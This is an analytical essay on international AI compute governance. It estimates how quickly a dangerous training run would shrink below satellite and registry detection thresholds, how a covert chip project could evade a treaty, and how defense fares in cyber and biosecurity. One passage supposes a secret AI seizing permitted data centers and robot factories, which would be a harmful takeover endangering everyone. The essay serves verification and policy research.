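Software should favour the defender, because a company can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws, and gave about 50 partners early access for defensive work. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. This is close to what Pilz and colleagues had predicted, since a leading developer encountered a dangerous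 capability and gave defenders access to it first.

Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic acknowledged in May that the main limit was now how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The record may miss some repairs, and some findings are not real vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But these problems seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between findings and fixes.

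The backlog extends well beyond Anthropic's findings. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed worldwide this year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found. Recent outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere suggest that rushed patches are breaking things.

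So far, attackers seem to have made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it attributed to Anthropic's work and knew of attacks on only two. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similarly low rate for AI-discovered flaws in July. A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them. However, about four-fifths of Anthropic's findings are still private, so attackers could not have read about them. Any flaw that remains unpatched will still be there when an attacker has a model as good as Mythos.

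Early access therefore helped defenders, but it has not yet made the capability safe to spread. With enough time it might, at least for the flaws that a model of that level can find. Heim and Koessler say a compute threshold should depend partly on society's ability to cope with attacks. By that reasoning, an agreement could relax a limit on hacking ability as defenders fixed those flaws.

### Pathogens

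Defending against a disease involves physical work that a better model may not speed up much. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that producing and distributing a vaccine could be much harder than designing and releasing a weapon, even if public institutions had far more compute than the attacker. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on software, but it consistently points in the opposite direction.

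Some defenses work without a cure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests sequencing genetic material in wastewater to look for fragments that are increasing almost exponentially. This might reveal an outbreak earlier, though people would already be infected. Pilz and colleagues also suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. These measures could stop an attacker who already had the necessary knowledge, so an undetected training run would matter less if governments enforced them well.

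A leading developer can also refuse to help a suspicious user. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Anthropic could block them because they were using its service, but it would have no control over a model that someone else had trained in secret. Even for known models, safeguards are hard to design when developers can't predict how some AI systems will behave, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) note in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

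*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because it would have to work well enough in every area that matters. Even if it failed only against pathogens, inspectors would still need to look for threshold-level runs, no matter how far ahead the best-equipped defenders were. A lead at the frontier is therefore better protection against hackers than against people who want to start an epidemic.

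### Three kinds of agreement

The two views of danger have different consequences for a cap on the largest runs, a ban on a named capability and a freeze on all progress.

| Agreement | What a violator wants | Run that inspectors must find |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest runs | A better model than lawful developers have | One above the cap, if everyone has the same methods |
| Ban on a named capability | The banned capability | One that needs less compute each year |
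| Freeze on all progress | Anything better than the frozen frontier | One that needs less compute as secret methods improve |

Suppose an agreement caps every run at 10^26 FLOP and training methods become ten times as efficient over the next year. Developers who complied could then train models that would previously have taken 10^27 FLOP. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would only match what they could do a year earlier, so a violator with the same methods would have to exceed the cap to overtake them. Inspectors could keep looking for runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the power needed for such a run would fall only as chips improved.

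This is a strong argument for a cap if the danger is decisive advantage, but it depends on violators and lawful developers having the same methods. A violator with a secret method ten times as efficient as everyone else's could match the lawful frontier with 10^25 FLOP. Plan A would make all AI research public, which would reduce that risk but also give a hidden project every published improvement. The plan therefore calls for most lawful progress to come from larger training runs, since a hidden project can copy an algorithm but not the chips.

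A compute cap is much less useful if the danger is a fixed level of capability, because better methods would eventually let developers reach that level while staying under the cap. A ban on the capability itself addresses this, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller runs. They would also have to test models, since they cannot tell from a FLOP count what a model can do.

A ban on one capability lets leading developers keep improving their models in other ways and use them for defense. For hacking, the ban might need to last only until the main repairs were done, but for pathogens there may be no obvious date when governments could safely lift it.

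A freeze leaves defenders with the models they already have, though they could still run more copies. It also makes the two dangers coincide, since any model beyond the frozen level would put its owner in the lead. Pilz and colleagues warn that during a long pause, the access effect would gradually let more people build models that leading developers had agreed not to build. A ban on research would slow this, but it is very hard to verify for small-scale research.

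A freeze would also have to last. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 and that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. If a freeze collapsed, any state that had cheated would start the next race with a lead.

### A hidden project with 100,000 chips

In an online discussion of Plan A, one reader proposed dismantling the supply chain for AI chips, including the factories and their equipment. Another participant, apparently one of the plan's authors, objected that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage by violating Plan A but might gain a lot by violating this kind of freeze.

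The difference comes from what everyone else is doing. Roughly half of the 200 million H100-equivalents in Plan A's scenario are for AI research and development. If the covert project had 100,000 hidden chips, each equal to one H100, it would have about 0.1% as much computing as the lawful projects, which would also be improving. The reply then described a hypothetical freeze lasting until 2040 while governments argued over how to restart. By then, the covert project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as those of 2030. Its 100,000 chips could do the work of 1 million to 10 million chips running the 2030 algorithms, and it might be only a few years from automating AI research.

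The reader was less worried, and put the chance that spies would find the project above 70%. The reader also said that most chips break after about five years of use. If that is right, a project that could not replace its chips would have lost most of its computing power long before 2040. Inspectors enforcing a freeze would then gain more from making sure nobody was producing new chips than from searching for old ones. According to the reply, the outcome was not obvious either way.

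The reader also thought a secret AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over the huge data centers and robot factories that the plan allows. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a related concern about a government that openly breaks the agreement. Such a government might use its declared data centers for forbidden research and gain a decisive lead so quickly that a delay of days in the response "could be fatal". Inspectors would already know where these sites are, but they would need to notice the change of use almost immediately.

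If the danger depends on a fixed level of capability, the covert project looks much more threatening under any of these agreements. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If that were enough to train a model that could help someone make a pathogen, it would matter little that lawful projects had a thousand times as much computing power.

Even if the danger is a covert project gaining a decisive advantage, Plan A's protection would weaken over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would raise a shared limit on capabilities through the early 2030s, then pause in the middle of the decade at about the level of top human geniuses. During the pause, a covert project could start to catch up with the lawful frontier. Plan A expects lie detectors and better monitoring to rule out such a project by 2040. Inspectors would need to rule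 one out with some confidence by the start of the pause, when a covert project could already draw on several years of algorithmic improvements.

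## A worked projection to 2035

The size of the run that inspectors would have to rule out by then depends on how fast two numbers fall: the FLOP that a capability takes and the electricity that each FLOP takes. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. On H100s, a 100-day run of that size draws about 38 MW. After n years, a developer using the methods and chips of the time would need

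power = 38 MW / (software gain × gain in energy efficiency)^n

Both gains compound annually, and the values here are assumptions. In the slow case, a ban on AI research works fairly well and holds the software gain to 1.5-fold a year. Chips become only 6% more efficient each year, as they might if the agreement also restrained chipmakers. The middle case has the same software gain, but chips improve by 25% a year. The fast case uses the older estimate of threefold a year for software and has chips improve by 40% a year, which is about the measured rate.

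| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in one year | 1.5 × 1.06 = 1.59 | 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875 | 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 |
| Gain in nine years | about 65 | about 286 | about 407,000 |
| Power, end of 2026 | 38 MW | 38 MW | 38 MW |
| 2027 | 24 MW | 20 MW | 9 MW |
| 2028 | 15 MW | 11 MW | 2.2 MW |
| 2029 | 9.5 MW | 5.8 MW | 510 kW |
| 2030 | 5.9 MW | 3.1 MW | 120 kW |
| 2031 | 3.7 MW | 1.6 MW | 29 kW |
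| 2032 | 2.4 MW | 870 kW | 6.9 kW |
| 2033 | 1.5 MW | 470 kW | 1.6 kW |
| 2034 | 930 kW | 250 kW | 390 watts |
| 2035 | 580 kW | 130 kW | 93 watts |

The run is too small for public catalogs to cover well, even at the start of the projection. Epoch AI's catalog mostly leaves out sites below about 100 MW, and a developer would need that much power only if it wanted to finish the run in 38 days.

| Power falls below | Slow | Middle | Fast |
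|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | before 2026 | before 2026 | spring 2026 |
| 10 MW | late 2029 | early 2029 | late 2027 |
| 1 MW | late 2034 | late 2032 | mid-2029 |

Satellites reliably detect data centers only above roughly 10 MW, so within three years they could no longer reliably detect this run, even in the slow case. The slow case differs from the middle case by restraining chipmakers as well as researchers, but this delays the drop below 10 MW by only about nine months. These dates are also slightly too late, because the 38 MW figure assumes H100s, which are no longer the most efficient chips. With B200s, the run would start at about 24 MW, and every date in the middle case would come about nine months sooner.

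A chip registry would do better than satellites. The number of H100-equivalents in a run depends on the software gain, not on the chips' electricity use, so it is the same in the slow and middle cases. In both, the run would take 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP by 2035, or about 750 H100-equivalents for 100 days. A cluster of that size would be 47 times the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, and the run would stay above the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP until 2038. In the fast case the run would take only 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about what one or two H100s can do in 100 days. That is below the 10^22 FLOP threshold under which MIRI would leave runs alone, partly so that hobbyists don't break the rules by accident.

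### How the assumed rates compare with measurements

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the newest estimate of the software gain, about 2.5-fold a year with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It pools four earlier measurements, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models and a sixth to each of three estimates from training. The slow and middle cases are at the bottom of that 1.5 to 7.5 range. Using 2.5 instead of 1.5 in the middle case would put the run at about 1.3 kilowatts in 2035, roughly what one H100 needs today.

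Catch-up rates, which are more relevant to a violator copying an existing capability, are higher still. At tenfold a year, the middle case would end at five milliwatts, which is absurd. The middle case is therefore a poor central forecast for a world without an agreement, because it assumes that something is already slowing software progress.

A research ban might do so. Small runs may also gain less than large ones, which could have the same effect. The October paper's lowest input, which counts only improvements that help runs of every size, is about 1.1-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year, and attributes almost all of that to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which developers cannot repeat. But 10^18 FLOP is far smaller than any run in the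 three cases, so this estimate probably understates what a violator would gain.

A limit on computing might also slow the research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithmic progress follows investment in compute. When its model uses OpenAI's projection of its future compute, AI systems that can reliably do month-long tasks arrive seven years later. The model rules out AI systems improving their own software without more compute, which Davidson and Houlden study in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They think such an acceleration would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year. If that happened, progress could for a while be faster than even the fast case assumes.

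Two sites provide a check on the hardware rates. Colossus 2 uses about 845 watts of IT power for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents on 1,750 MW at the end of 2028, or 343 watts each. Efficiency would therefore improve nearly 2.5-fold in two years, or 1.57-fold a year, faster than any of the three cases assumes. But this compares only two sites, and the New Mexico campus has no chips yet.

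### Where a floor might lie

The fast case ends at 93 watts, which is a sign that the trend must break rather than a forecast. A run that now takes 29,000 H100s would need about as much power as an incandescent light bulb. With the 60-fold annual software gain in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, power would fall that low before the end of 2029. Researchers would run out of efficiency gains before reaching that level, but nobody knows at what point.

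Human learning is one rough guide to how far software is from its limits, and Davidson and Houlden also use it this way. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* puts the brain's computing at about 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the top speed of one H100. Over 20 years, that is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. In the fast case, the training run would fall below this level in 2031, and by 2035 it would use only as much computing as a brain does in two months.

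This comparison could underestimate or overestimate the compute needed. Evolution has already done part of the brain's training, so an AI starting from nothing might need much more. But a dangerous capability might be much narrower than everything a 20-year-old knows, and so need less. A reader who replied to MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thinks even superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100. The reader advised designing an agreement that does not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

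A floor of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would not make threshold-level runs easier to detect by satellite. On the fast case's 2035 chips, a 100-day run of that size would draw about 12 kilowatts, a small part of what a single modern rack draws. The floor would make these runs much easier to detect through a registry, because each would still need about 180 H100-equivalents, far above MIRI's limit of 16.

Scale dependence would slow the fall in a small run's power draw without stopping it. If small runs benefited only from the improvements that help every size, at 1.1-fold a year, the middle case would end at 2.2 MW instead of 130 kW. With the slow case's chips as well, the run would still draw about 10 MW in 2035. Of the outcomes supported by any measurement, this is probably the most favourable for a verifier, but the measurement covers only a few of the changes developers have made.

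### The largest site in 2035

The power of the largest site has recently grown about 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November 2026 put Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 MW, but Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,246 MW and is now the largest. Nine more years of 2.3-fold growth would bring the largest site to about 2,200 GW, roughly twice China's average electricity use, so the upper trend can't continue to 2035 either.

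Construction plans already imply slower growth. Microsoft's Fairwater campus is planned to reach 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028, which implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year from Colossus 2 today. In its analysis of record-holding sites, Epoch AI expected a lull until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the earlier trend in computing capacity. If growth continued at 1.5-fold a year, a single site would reach 48 GW at the end of 2035.

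The cost makes 48 GW doubtful. The New Mexico campus should cost $66.3 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate 48 GW would cost $1.8 trillion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year. A 10 GW site would cost about $380 billion, which is affordable if spending keeps growing. Anthropic's spending is rising fourfold a year and would pass $380 billion in less than two years at that pace.

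Finding the power in one place may be harder. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that the project's seven American sites have a combined planned capacity of just over 9 GW, comparable to New York City's peak demand. Several will generate their own electricity because the queues for grid connections are long. Plans for the New Mexico site include up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells.

A national effort might not need a much larger site. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a project drawing on America's spending on AI hardware could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents. If that computing power came from chips as efficient as those planned for New Mexico, it would draw about 9 GW. A limit of 10 GW for one campus is therefore a reasonable guess. If the largest site grows 1.5-fold a year, it will reach that limit in early 2032.

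| End of year | Largest site | Ratio to the run, slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.2 GW | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 2029 | 4.2 GW | 440 | 730 | 8,200 |
| 2032 | 10 GW | 4,300 | 11,000 | 1.4 million |
| 2035 | 10 GW | 17,000 | 75,000 | 107 million |

The ratios are approximate because the figures for the largest site leave out cooling and other overhead, which would add 20 to 40%. The ratio grows mostly because the threshold-level run shrinks. In the middle case, the run shrinks 286-fold while the largest site grows eightfold. Even if no site outgrew Colossus 2, the ratio would reach about 9,400.

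A ratio of 75,000 would make detection harder at declared sites as well as hidden ones. To rule out a run for the same capability at a 10 GW site in 2035, inspectors would have to verify more than 99.998% of the site's work over 100 days, compared with about 98% at Colossus 2 today. A few broken meters could leave more than 0.002% unverified. A hidden 130 kW site would also be cheap, at about $5 million based on New Mexico's cost per megawatt.

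### Which input matters most

Changing one input of the middle case at a time shows how much each affects the 130 kW it reaches in 2035.

| Input | Range tried | Power in 2035 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gain a year | 1.1 to 3 | 2.2 MW to 260 watts | about 8,000-fold |
| FLOP needed in 2026 | 10^27 to 10^25 | 1.3 MW to 13 kW | 100-fold |
| Gain in energy efficiency a year | 1.06 to 1.4 | 580 kW to 48 kW | 12-fold |
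| Length of the run | 50 to 300 days | 270 kW to 44 kW | 6-fold |

The software gain affects the projection most because it compounds and because researchers know so little about it. A 29% error in the annual rate changes the answer tenfold over nine years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a similar result from simulations of whether AI progress could accelerate on its own. The efficiency rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in those simulations, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

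The starting point affects the dates more than the table suggests. If the dangerous capability needed 10^27 FLOP in 2026, the run would start at 380 MW and every date in the middle case would be three years and eight months later. At 10^28 FLOP, which is beyond what any single site can do today in 100 days, the slow case would stay above 10 MW until 2039. Satellites could then be useful for most of a long agreement. The same is true of any capability nobody has reached yet that turns out to need a lot of compute, which may include superintelligence. MIRI stresses that nobody knows how many FLOP superintelligence would take.

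Run length is the only input a violator can choose freely. A developer could spread the run over 300 days and cut its power draw to a third. But a longer run gives inspectors and whistleblowers more time to find it, and the developer's methods would be out of date by the end.

### How long others expect verification to last

Few publications estimate how long verification through chips and data centers would remain workable, and most of their estimates are judgments with no calculation behind them. The exception is Plan A, which bases its estimate of ten years on a model of what a secret project could do with the untracked share of the chips.

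Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be "technically sufficient if implemented today", but they expect advances in AI to weaken it and think a halt might have to last for decades. This is their opinion of their own proposal, and they do not estimate how fast it would weaken, but the arithmetic above gives some idea. For a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP to stay above their 10^24 limit for 20 years, software efficiency would have to improve by less than 1.26-fold a year on average. That 26% gain is half the yearly gain in the slow case, so the research ban would have to work very well, or the limit would have to come down.

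*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It classes rules on data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, even assuming rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across small data centers. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls the outlook cautiously optimistic. The paper bases its conclusion on a detailed analysis of hardware and institutions, but includes no numerical model of how long the verification methods would remain effective.

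Five years of effort starting now would end in late 2031. By then the run would draw 3.7 MW in the slow case, 1.6 MW in the middle case and 29 kW in the fast one. The Oxford methods might well verify the work of any data center that inspectors could enter, but satellites could no longer reliably find the run's site in any of the three cases. The verification system would therefore work for such a run only if states started tracking chips well before the rest of the system was ready.

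The longest estimate is also the least formal. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter proposed heavily restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithmic research continue more slowly, and thought this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years "on its own". A narrower danger, such as AI help with a pathogen, could arrive much sooner under the same restrictions.

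The same arithmetic can date Barnett's condition for the end of compute governance, which is that a single consumer graphics card can train a dangerous model. If such a card draws 500 watts, the 10^26 FLOP capability meets that condition in late 2034 in the fast case, late 2044 in the middle case and early 2051 in the slow case.
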